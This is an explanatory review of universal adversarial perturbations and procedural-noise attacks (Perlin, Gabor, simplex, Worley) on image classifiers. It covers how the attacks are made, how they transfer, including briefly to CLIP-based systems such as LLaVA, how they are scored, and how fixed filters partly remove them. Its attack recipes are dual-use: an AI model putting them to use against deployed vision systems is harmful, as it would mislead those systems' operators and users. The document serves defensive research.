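# Denoising and pre-trained robust models as defences against universal adversarial noise

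## What is image-agnostic adversarial noise, and how is a defence against it scored?

Image-agnostic adversarial noise, usually called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), is a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. Attackers make some UAPs by optimising a pattern against a particular model. They generate others, known as procedural noise, with texture functions from computer graphics, which requires no access to any model. The two main defences are to clean the image before classifying it and to use a classifier whose training has already made it harder to attack.

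An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and returns a score for every category it knows. It predicts the category with the highest score. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) includes a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier scores at 0.706 for "tabby". Adding a faint texture changes the top prediction to "shower curtain", at 0.236, and lowers the score for "tabby" to 0.157, though a person still sees the same cat.

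The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training instead.

### From one image to nearly all images

Early attacks computed a new perturbation for each picture. The attacker computed the model's gradients, which measure how the error changes with each pixel value, and then shifted the pixels in the direction that raised the error, in either one step or many small ones.

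Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one perturbation could serve for most pictures, and the computer-vision conference CVPR published the paper in 2017. Write $\hat k(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image $x$. They looked for a single pattern $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

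$\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern, and $1-\delta$ is the share of images whose label has to change. Their algorithm starts from a blank pattern and works through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern leaves an image's label unchanged, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to the pattern, and projects the result back inside the size limit. It makes several passes and stops once the pattern changes enough labels.

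The algorithm used 10,000 training images to compute a separate pattern for each of six networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels. Each pattern changed its network's labels for 78% to 94% of 50,000 images that the algorithm had never used. For GoogLeNet, one of the six, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still changed more than 30% of labels.

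On the network CaffeNet, a random pattern changed about 10% of labels, while a universal pattern of the same overall length changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. The smallest change that moves an image out of its category points in related directions for many different images, so a small set of directions accounts for most of these changes. When they drew a random pattern from within that set, it changed nearly 38% of labels without further optimisation.

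### Why an attacker would want a universal pattern

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes universal patterns as arguably a greater threat than image-specific ones because they require less computation. The attacker computes the pattern in advance and then only has to add it to each new image, so it can be used on a stream of images that nobody has seen yet.

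The pattern may also work on models other than the one it was computed on. In the 2016 experiments, a pattern computed on the network VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the five other networks, while GoogLeNet's pattern changed only 39% to 46% on the others. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that researchers have since extended universal patterns to object detection and to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel.

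The strongest recent evidence of transfer concerns CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text and supply the visual part of many chatbots that accept images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised a pattern against a pool of 64 CLIP image encoders and tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. Across eight image datasets, it removed 75.6% of their accuracy on average. It also lowered caption scores on one dataset by 64.1% for BLIP2 and 29.6% for LLaVA-7B, two larger systems that were not used in the optimisation.

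Huang and colleagues found that patterns made on convolutional networks, the older design, which slides small filters across the image, transfer poorly to vision transformers, which process the image as a sequence of patches. Patterns made on vision transformers transfer better to convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several other recent studies with the same finding about convolutional patterns.

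Most tests of transfer make the attack too easy. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, observe that the attacker's practice models and the target models usually share their training images and list of categories, which a real outsider might not know. When they attacked with three practice networks that shared both, the targets' accuracy dropped by 57.8% on average. They then trained practice networks of the same or similar design on pictures gathered separately from the web. These reduced accuracy by 33.6% when trained on two categories, 40.3% with 14, and 53.9% with about 25. An outsider can still do a lot of damage, but many published transfer figures probably overstate how well the attack works.

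### How large a change the attacker may make

Any classifier fails if the attacker may repaint the picture, so every test needs a limit. The commonest is a bound on the maximum norm of the perturbation $s$:

$$\|s\|_\infty=\max_i |s_i|\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

No pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, but all of them may change by that much at once. Some experiments instead use the Euclidean norm $\|s\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which limits the total change but allows a few pixels to change a lot.

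Units cause needless trouble here. Some researchers store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and others rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so the same budget can appear as 16 or as 0.063. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, use the rescaled form. Dividing by 255, or multiplying by it, puts everything on one footing:

| Experiments | Budget as printed | On the 0–1 scale | As a fraction of 255 |
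|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.0155, 0.031, 0.0465 | the same | about 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10 | 0.039 | 10/255 |
| Huang and colleagues | 12/255 | 0.047 | 12/255 |
| Co and colleagues | 16 | 0.063 | 16/255 |

An attacker may change each pixel value by a third more at 16/255 than at 12/255, so error rates from the two settings are not directly comparable.

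The maximum norm is also only a rough measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Co and colleagues remark that broad, slowly varying patterns look more conspicuous than fine ones at the same budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend such norms on the grounds that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although withstanding the small changes does not guarantee that it will withstand realistic attacks.

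Most of the test images come from two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use contains photographs from the web in 1,000 categories, including 50,000 validation images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, 10,000 of them for testing.

### Counting the errors

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's scores for image $x$, $\tau(x)$ the true category, and $X$ the set of test images. The universal evasion rate of a pattern $s$, as Co and colleagues define it, is the share of images that the model gets wrong with the pattern in place:

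$$\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \arg\max f(x+s)\neq\tau(x)\}|}{|X|},\qquad \|s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still gets right. For a single fixed noise pattern, it and the share the model gets wrong add up to 100%. Yan and colleagues use the share wrong to score attacks and robust accuracy to score defences. Researchers also report robust accuracy for attacks that treat each image separately. The figure means little unless the reader knows the attack and its budget.

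The evasion rate includes images that the model would have got wrong anyway. Co and colleagues tested Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, on 5,000 pictures. It misclassified 22.3% of them without noise. They then tried 10,000 random noise patterns and 1,000 patterns of Perlin noise, a texture function from film graphics, at a strength of 16/255. The median evasion rate was 27.0% for random noise and 57.7% for Perlin noise. Subtracting the clean error leaves 4.7 percentage points of added error from random noise and 35.4 from Perlin noise.

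Huang and colleagues take yet another approach and divide the loss of accuracy by the clean accuracy. Applied to the same Inception v3 figures, the conventions give quite different numbers:

| Score | Median random pattern | Median Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Universal evasion rate | 27.0% | 57.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| Rise in error above the clean rate | 4.7 points | 35.4 points |
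| Share of clean accuracy lost | 6.0% | 45.6% |

The "fooling rate" used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is a different measure that counts every image whose label changes, even if the original label was wrong. Converting it into an evasion rate requires the results for individual images. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers instead count only images that the model first classified correctly.

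A per-image evasion rate gives the attacker a choice of patterns. For a set $S$ of them, it is the share of images on which at least one succeeds:

$$\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \exists\, s\in S \text{ with } \arg\max f(x+s)\neq\tau(x)\}|}{|X|},\qquad \|s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The per-image rate, which is the share of images that fail under at least one pattern in a set, can only grow as the set grows. No single random pattern fooled Inception v3 on more than 27.9% of the images, yet 46.8% of the images failed under at least one of the 10,000 patterns. For the 1,000 Perlin patterns, the per-image rate was 93.6%, against 73.2% for the best single pattern. Comparing a per-image rate from one experiment with a universal rate from another therefore means comparing different attacks.

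If $S$ contains every pattern within the budget, the per-image rate is at least as high as the universal rate of any single pattern. So a model that withstood all per-image attacks at 8/255 would also withstand all universal patterns at 8/255. In practice nobody can search the whole set, so researchers estimate the worst case with the best attacks they have.

Sometimes the attacker wants a particular wrong answer $y_t$, such as "speed limit" for every road sign. Sun and colleagues score this with a targeted success rate, which leaves out the images $X_t$ that belong to the target category already:

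$$\frac{|\{x\in X\setminus X_t:\ \arg\max f(x+s)=y_t\}|}{|X\setminus X_t|}.$$

A low targeted success rate can make a defence look better than it is. When Sun and colleagues retrained a VGG-19 network that had 70% clean accuracy on ImageNet, the attacker's success rate fell from 70.1% to 7.7%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 6.7% to 43.1%. Clean accuracy after retraining was about 66%, so the noise still lowered accuracy by about 23 points, even though it rarely produced the attacker's chosen answer.

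### Where a defence sits, and what the attacker knows about it

When *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* appeared in 2017, no dedicated defence against universal patterns existed. Most later defences either preprocess the input or change the model. A preprocessing defence puts a cleaning step $g$ in front of the classifier, so the prediction is $f(g(x+s))$. Defences that change the model usually use adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, and the new classifier's prediction is $f'(x+s)$. Both kinds can harm performance on ordinary pictures. For example, a filter that removes noise may also remove detail. Results should therefore include clean accuracy, measured with the defence switched on, alongside robust accuracy.

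The score also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's design, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker has none of these and can at most send the model images and see its outputs. Co and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the attacker can build a similar model from similar data and attack that first.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the classifier. An oblivious attack takes no account of the defence, while an adaptive attack uses full knowledge of it. An attacker may know every parameter of a classifier without knowing that a filter stands in front of it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, complain that many researchers claim white-box security while assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. They point out that even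 a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

Carlini and colleagues regard a defence's success against an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. Procedural noise is an oblivious attack whenever the attacker picks the texture without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker with the same budget could use the same texture or find a more damaging perturbation, so robust accuracy against that texture is an upper limit on the defence's robust accuracy against an adaptive attacker.

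## How can computer-graphics noise fool a classifier?

Procedural noise was first used to draw natural-looking textures for films. A short function takes a pixel's coordinates and a few parameters and returns a brightness, so a program can generate a texture of any size without storing an image. Co and colleagues tested these textures as attacks because the textures resemble the stripes and swirls in optimised UAPs. Each of their patterns has only four parameters and can be generated without training images.

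### The four families

Perlin noise starts from a square grid laid over the image. The function assigns each grid point $(i,j)$ a pseudo-random direction $q_{ij}$. For a pixel at $(x,y)$ it takes the four surrounding grid points, computes $q_{ij}\cdot(x-i,\,y-j)$ for each, and blends the four values with the smooth curve $s(t)=6t^5-15t^4+10t^3$. The result, $p(x,y)$, is a gently rolling surface. Co and colleagues add up copies of this surface at finer and finer scales, known as octaves, and put the total through a sine function:

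$$S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega}p\!\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\ \frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right),\qquad G(x,y)=\sin\!\big(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\big).$$

The wavelengths $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set how far the pattern stretches horizontally and vertically. The number of octaves $\Omega$, from 1 to 4, controls the fine detail. The sine turns each slope of the surface into alternating light and dark bands, like contour lines on a map, and a larger $\phi$ produces more bands.

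Gabor noise consists of many small striped patches at random points. Each patch is a cosine wave that fades out from its centre under a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

$$g=\exp\!\big(-\pi\sigma^2\rho^2\big)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}\right),\qquad \rho=\sqrt{x^2+y^2},\qquad u=x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega,$$

where $\rho$ is the pixel's distance from the centre of the patch and $u$ is its position across the stripes.

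The full pattern adds up the patches at all the random points $(x_i,y_i)$, in $\xi$ different orientations:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{1}{\xi}\sum_{n=1}^{\xi}\sum_i g\!\left(x-x_i,\,y-y_i;\ \sigma,\lambda,\omega+\frac{n\pi}{\xi}\right).$$

$\lambda$ is the width of one light-and-dark cycle, and $\omega$ is the angle of the stripes. When $\xi=1$, all the stripes run the same way, and larger values make the texture look much the same in every direction. Co and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as the width of the Gaussian, but in the formula as printed, a larger $\sigma$ makes each patch narrower. A last step evens out the contrast so that the bands range fully from dark to light.

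Yan and colleagues added two more families. One is simplex noise, a variant of Perlin noise that takes less computation and divides the plane into triangles instead of squares. Each nearby corner contributes its random direction multiplied by the pixel's offset, weighted by $\max(0,\,r^2-d^2)^4$, where $d$ is the distance to the corner and $r^2$ is usually 0.5 or 0.6. Unlike Perlin noise, the texture has no visible grain along the axes. They computed it in two, three and four dimensions. Its main setting is the grid step, which is 40 pixels for ImageNet pictures.

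Worley noise scatters $N$ random points and shades each pixel by its distance to the nearest one,

$$W(x,y)=\min_{i\le N}\sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2},$$

which gives a texture of irregular cells. More points make smaller cells. The algorithm that Yan and colleagues print also colours the chosen points red, so their version combines a smooth distance map with isolated dots.

### Error rates on undefended networks

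Co and colleagues drew the parameters of their 1,000 Perlin patterns at random. They tested 1,000 Gabor patterns in the same way, at 16/255 and on the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The universal evasion rates on Inception v3 were as follows:

| Pattern's rank within its family | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
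| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

Random noise has almost the same effect every time, but the effect of procedural noise varies widely from pattern to pattern. Some Gabor and Perlin patterns do no more harm than random noise, so a test of a defence on one or two patterns may happen to use only weak ones.

A strong pattern on one network tends to be strong on others. Evasion rates correlated at 0.80 or more between networks, and a single Perlin pattern gave these results on the four undefended ones (Inception ResNet v2 is a larger relative of Inception v3):

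| Network | Error without noise | Error with the pattern | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 51.5 points |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 50.9 points |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.1 points |

This pattern's rate on Inception v3 equals the highest of all 1,000, so the table shows what an attacker can achieve after selecting one of the best patterns. Finding a strong pattern takes few queries, though. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next parameters to try. Using 50 pictures and the network's top label for each, the search found a Perlin pattern with a 71.4% evasion rate on the separate set of 5,000 pictures. It settled within 100 trials, or about 5,000 classifications.

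An attacker who can also see the model's probabilities can search for a pattern for each picture. This search succeeded on 91.6% of the pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly, with a limit of 100 queries per picture and an average of seven per success. A query-based attack that can change each pixel independently succeeded on 36.7% under the same limit. With 10,000 queries it reached 96.9%, because it can produce perturbations that no Perlin function can.

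Every network misclassified one large group of images under most noise patterns and another group under hardly any. The groups were largely the same for Perlin and Gabor noise, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92.

The effect persists at a smaller budget. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) tested 1,000 Gabor patterns at about 12/255 and counted changed predictions rather than errors. The median pattern changed 55.5% of VGG-19's predictions, compared with 21.0% for random noise. ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so resistance to one kind of noise does not reliably predict resistance to another.

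Yan and colleagues tested their two families at about 12/255 on all 50,000 validation pictures. An automated search produced the design of their fourth network, NAS.

| Network | Simplex noise (4D) | Worley noise (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Inception v3 | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| NAS | 36.2% | 41.8% |

Worley noise is clearly damaging on ImageNet, but the simplex figures are doubtful. In a later table for the same attack and budget, Yan and colleagues report accuracies on undefended Inception v3 that imply an error rate of only 26.7% for simplex noise, about five points above their figure for Gaussian noise, and 67.7% for Worley noise, close to the earlier result. Their CIFAR-10 experiments gave 20% to 39% for the same two patterns, but the simplex results for two of the four networks match to four decimal places in all three dimensions,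 probably because of a copying error.

Yan and colleagues conclude that their two families beat Perlin noise. The later table puts Worley noise well ahead on Inception v3, at 67.7% against 46.6% for Perlin and 42.2% for Gabor noise. But they hand-picked the settings for each family, and Co and colleagues' results show how much the settings matter. A fair ranking would need many random patterns from every family, all at the same budget.

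### Comparison with optimised patterns

Between procedural noise and the original UAPs lies a third kind of pattern, the data-free UAP. The attacker optimises it against a network but uses no real pictures. Fast Feature Fool, from 2017, does this by driving up the activations, or internal responses, in all of the network's convolutional layers. GD-UAP, from 2018, adds a check on how many pixels have already reached the limit. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, write its objective as

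$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\big\|A_i(z+\delta)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $z$ is random noise standing in for a picture and $A_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Abnormally large activations in the early layers then disturb everything that the later layers compute from them.

Yan and colleagues compared their patterns with these methods on VGG-19 at a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255:

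| Pattern | Network used to make it | Evasion rate on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Worley noise, 100 points | none | 56.0% |
| Simplex noise, 4D | none | 55.2% |
| GD-UAP without pictures | VGG-F | 54.3% |
| GD-UAP without pictures | VGG-19 | 52.3% |
| Fast Feature Fool | VGG-19 | 51.0% |
| Original UAP | GoogLeNet | 39.9% |

The table does not show that procedural noise is stronger than optimised noise. The original UAP was made on GoogLeNet, so its 39.9% measures how well it transfers to VGG-19, not how well it works on the network it was made for. The GD-UAP figure, 52.25%, also looks too low. Lee and colleagues report that GD-UAP changes 87.3% of VGG-19's labels at 10/255. Changing a correct label always causes an error, and VGG-19 mislabels about 29% of clean images, so the evasion rate can be at most 29 percentage points below 87.3%. It must therefore be at least 58%, which is higher than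 any rate in the table. Yan and colleagues report the same 52.25% for a GD-UAP made on GoogLeNet with real pictures, so one entry may be a copy of the other.

Procedural noise compares better with per-image attacks transferred from another network. Yan and colleagues made three sets of these attacks on Inception v3, with perturbations of about 12/255, and applied them to VGG-19. The error rates were 29% to 40%, compared with about 29% when VGG-19 is not attacked.

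Optimised patterns have since become much stronger. Researchers largely replaced the 2016 algorithm with gradient steps over batches of images, and in 2018 some trained neural networks to generate the patterns. Lee and colleagues improved the data-free kind by using the unfinished pattern in place of photographs. They add noise to it, crop and enlarge parts, rotate, rescale or shuffle the crops, and give more weight to the crops that the pattern affects least. A pattern made this way on ResNet-152 changed 77.7% of labels on average across four other networks. A pattern made with real ImageNet pictures by a leading 2023 method averaged 69.1% on the same four.

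Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, vary the model's parameters and the data during optimisation so that the pattern does not become too specialised to one fixed network. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolve patterns with a genetic algorithm instead of using gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on a vision transformer. They limit the average squared change instead of the largest change to any pixel, so these results are not comparable with those at 10/255. Unlike both methods, procedural noise requires no optimisation.

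### Edges and the early layers

The first layers of an image network respond to simple local features such as edges and patches of colour, and many of their filters look like Gabor patches. Co and colleagues suggest that procedural noise triggers these filters across the image and so corrupts the information that later layers receive. Networks trained on natural images learn similar early filters, which would explain why the same pattern can fool several of them.

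Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, provide the most direct evidence. They chose one layer at a time and computed the pattern that would disturb its output most. For a small change $\varepsilon$, the change in layer $i$ is roughly $J_i(x)\,\varepsilon$, where $J_i$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives with respect to the pixels, so they looked for the pattern that maximises

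$$\sum_{x\in X_b}\|J_i(x)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q\quad\text{with}\quad \|\varepsilon\|_\infty=10 .$$

The batch $X_b$ contained only 64 pictures. Patterns aimed at early layers had edge-like textures that closely resemble procedural noise, and the most effective pattern for each network targeted the earliest of the four layers reported. On ResNet-50, a pattern aimed at the first layer changed 44% of labels, while those aimed at later layers changed 34% or 35%. But the trend is uneven on VGG-19, where the rate fell from 60% at the earliest reported layer to 33% at the next, then rose to 52%.

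The evidence for procedural noise itself is indirect, since it relies on the patterns looking similar. A direct test would record how the early layers respond to Perlin and Gabor noise. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu left that test to future work.

### Texture bias

Another possible explanation is that networks rely on texture to identify objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that networks tended to classify the images by texture, while people classified them by shape. If networks do rely on texture, spreading a new texture over a picture should mislead them.

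The errors are mostly spread across many categories, whereas a pattern that worked by resembling one category's surface should produce errors mostly in that category. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, even the most common wrong label accounted for no more than 10% of the images. Some errors did cluster, though. One Gabor pattern sent 37.8% of the images it affected to "window screen", and Perlin noise often produced "brain coral".

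Co and colleagues also tested YOLO v3, a detector that locates objects as well as naming them. They applied 1,000 patterns of each kind at 16/255 to 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects correctly. One Gabor pattern reduced the score to 0.09, while random noise left it at about 0.34. The detector mostly missed people rather than reporting people who were not there. Co and colleagues take these results as evidence against a pure texture account, because detection also depends on position. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since a detector could also use texture to locate objects.

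Training a network to rely on shape does not remove the weakness either. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet that replaces each picture's texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) optimised UAPs at 10/255 against ResNet-50s trained on different mixtures of the two datasets. A pattern made for the ordinary network caused 92.5% errors on that network, and one made for the network trained only on stylised pictures caused 92.4% errors on that one. The ordinary network's pattern caused only 48.3% errors on the stylised network, which already misclassified about 40% of clean pictures. Training on stylised pictures therefore changed which patterns fooled the network without making it less vulnerable to patterns made for it. A fixed Perlin texture might do less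 damage than these optimised patterns because it cannot be tailored to the new weakness.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the texture bias itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the earlier test pictures had texture across the background as well as the object, and that the added texture carried pieces of contour with it, so they removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the exact percentages may not hold for other pictures. Still, heavy reliance on small contours fits the early-layer explanation well,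 because banded noise fills a picture with false contours.

### The width of the bands

Yan and colleagues attribute the effect partly to high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. They also explain it by analogy with shadows that confuse the human eye, but they did not test the analogy, and people have no trouble recognising the altered pictures.

Perlin and Gabor noise gave conflicting results on frequency. For Perlin noise, a higher $\phi$, which means thinner and more numerous bands, went with more errors on undefended networks and on YOLO v3. For Gabor noise, wider bands went with more errors, and the correlation was at least 0.52 on every classifier. Bands of intermediate width may be the most harmful in both families, which a linear correlation would not reveal, but Co and colleagues did not test this. Given the Gabor result, a defender cannot safely assume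 that harmful noise is always fine-grained. Smoothing can remove thin bands, but broad ones are hard to distinguish from the picture's real shading and contours.

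## Do fixed image filters remove the noise?

Fixed filters remove fine noise fairly well and broad noise badly, and procedural noise can be fine or broad. A fixed filter applies a set rule to every image, such as averaging neighbouring pixels, so it needs no training and very little computation. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) timed several filters on an ordinary processor. Blurring an image took 0.15 milliseconds and JPEG compression took 0.74, while the classifiers took 390 or more. But the same rule acts on both the noise and the picture, so a filter strong enough to remove the noise also removes detail that the classifier needs.

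### Smoothing filters

A Gaussian filter, or Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weight of a pixel at distance $d$ is proportional to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. Blurring a noisy picture gives the same result as blurring the picture and the noise separately and adding them up, so the effect on the noise can be worked out alone. If a wave repeats every $\lambda$ pixels, the blur multiplies its strength by

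$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\right).$$

| Wave repeats every | Strength left at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 73% | 29% | under 1% |
| 8 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 16 pixels | 98% | 93% | 73% |
| 36 pixels | over 99% | 98% | 94% |

With $\sigma$ at 1 pixel, a 4-pixel wave keeps 29% of its strength and a 36-pixel wave keeps 98%, so broad bands of noise pass through with slightly softer edges. The blur weakens detail in the picture by the same percentages. With $\sigma$ at 2 pixels, it weakens a 16-pixel band by only about a quarter but removes nearly all detail at the 4-pixel scale, such as whiskers or small lettering.

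A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small square around it. It removes isolated specks completely and keeps the outlines of large objects sharper than averaging does. In a 3×3 square, an isolated line one pixel wide covers three of the nine pixels, so the filter removes it. A line two pixels wide covers six of the nine when the square is centred on it, so it stays. The filter therefore removes thin noise, along with wires and hairs in the photograph, but leaves wider bands.

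The bilateral filter also averages neighbours, but it gives little weight to pixels whose brightness differs sharply from the centre's. For pixels $p$ and $q$ with values $x_p$ and $x_q$, the weight is

$$w(p,q)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_p-x_q)^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_s$ sets how far the filter reaches and $\sigma_r$ how large a difference in brightness it will smooth over. This suits noise with a small budget. At 12/255, light and dark bands differ by at most 24 grey levels, while the two sides of an object's outline may differ by 100. A well-chosen $\sigma_r$ smooths the bands and keeps the outline, although faint texture such as fur or cloth is lost with the noise. Bands wider than the filter's reach still survive, because all the pixels it averages lie in the same band.

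Total-variation minimisation looks for a new image $z$ that stays close to the input $x$ but has fewer ups and downs:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\sum_p (z_p-x_p)^2+\mu\sum_{p\sim q}|z_p-z_q| .$$

The second sum runs over neighbouring pixels, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Faint ripples add a lot to that sum, so the method flattens them, along with the texture of skin or grass. Bands that repeat every 36 pixels have one-ninth as many edges as bands that repeat every 4, so flattening the wider bands lowers the sum much less.

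### Compression, rounding and random resizing

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, most coarsely for fine waves. With the usual settings at quality 75, it stores a block's average brightness to the nearest grey level but the strength of the finest wave only in steps of about 12 levels. Faint, fine waves therefore tend to vanish, along with fine texture. A broad band that brightens a whole block by 12 levels remains almost unchanged.

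Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reduces images from 8 bits to 3, which leaves 8 levels out of 256. The rounding should erase changes much smaller than the gap between levels, but it also breaks smooth gradients such as skies into visible steps. It does little to remove a broad band of noise. At 4 bits, for example, the levels are 17 pixel values apart. If a band adds 12 to every pixel value in an area where the values are evenly spread, about 12 in every 17 pixels end up 17 higher after rounding than they would without the band. The rest are unchanged, so the area is still about 12 brighter on average.

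Random resizing and padding changes the image's size slightly and places it at a random position in a blank frame. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) say in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that this is meant to weaken the perturbation and make the model's gradients harder to compute. It reduces resolution a little and should disrupt noise that depends on exact pixel positions. Procedural noise should lose little of its effect, because a texture that covers the whole image looks much the same after a small shift.

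### The cost on clean pictures

Kherchouche and colleagues warn that denoising every image can reduce accuracy on clean ones, and they filter only the images that a separate detector flags. Mukta and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy on 500 pictures that the small network EfficientNetB0 had classified correctly. They did not retrain the network on filtered pictures.

| Filter | Clean accuracy lost, mild setting | Clean accuracy lost, strong setting |
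|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 8.2 points (σ = 0.5) | 36.8 points (σ = 2) |
| Median | 20.6 points (3×3) | 44.8 points (5×5) |
| JPEG | 9.0 points (quality 90) | 19.6 points (quality 50) |
| Bit-depth reduction | 10.8 points (6 bits) | 43.0 points (4 bits) |
| Shrinking and enlarging again | 17.0 points (to three-quarters) | 26.6 points (to half) |

These losses may be larger than usual. The image-quality scores for this network were the same for every filter. The paper attributes this to the way the network rescales its input, but the identical scores leave some doubt about the set-up. Larger models can lose much less. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that find buttons and other items on a screenshot. A blur of 1 pixel lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points for OS-Atlas and 0.6 points for UGround. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered it by 5.0 and 0.8 points, respectively.

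### A median filter in front of Inception v3

Co and colleagues partly avoided this drawback by retraining Inception v3 with a median filter in front of it, so that the network learned from filtered pictures. They tested 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns on the same 5,000 photographs, at budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Mean and median evasion rates fell by 13.2 to 16.9 percentage points for Perlin noise and by 7.2 to 10.8 points for Gabor noise.

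That is a worthwhile gain for such a simple step, but most of the problem remains. Even the largest reported falls would lower the median evasion rates at 16/255 only to about 41% for Perlin noise and 38% for Gabor noise. If the network's clean error stayed at 22.3%, the filter removed at most about half of the errors added by Perlin noise and about two-fifths of those added by Gabor noise.

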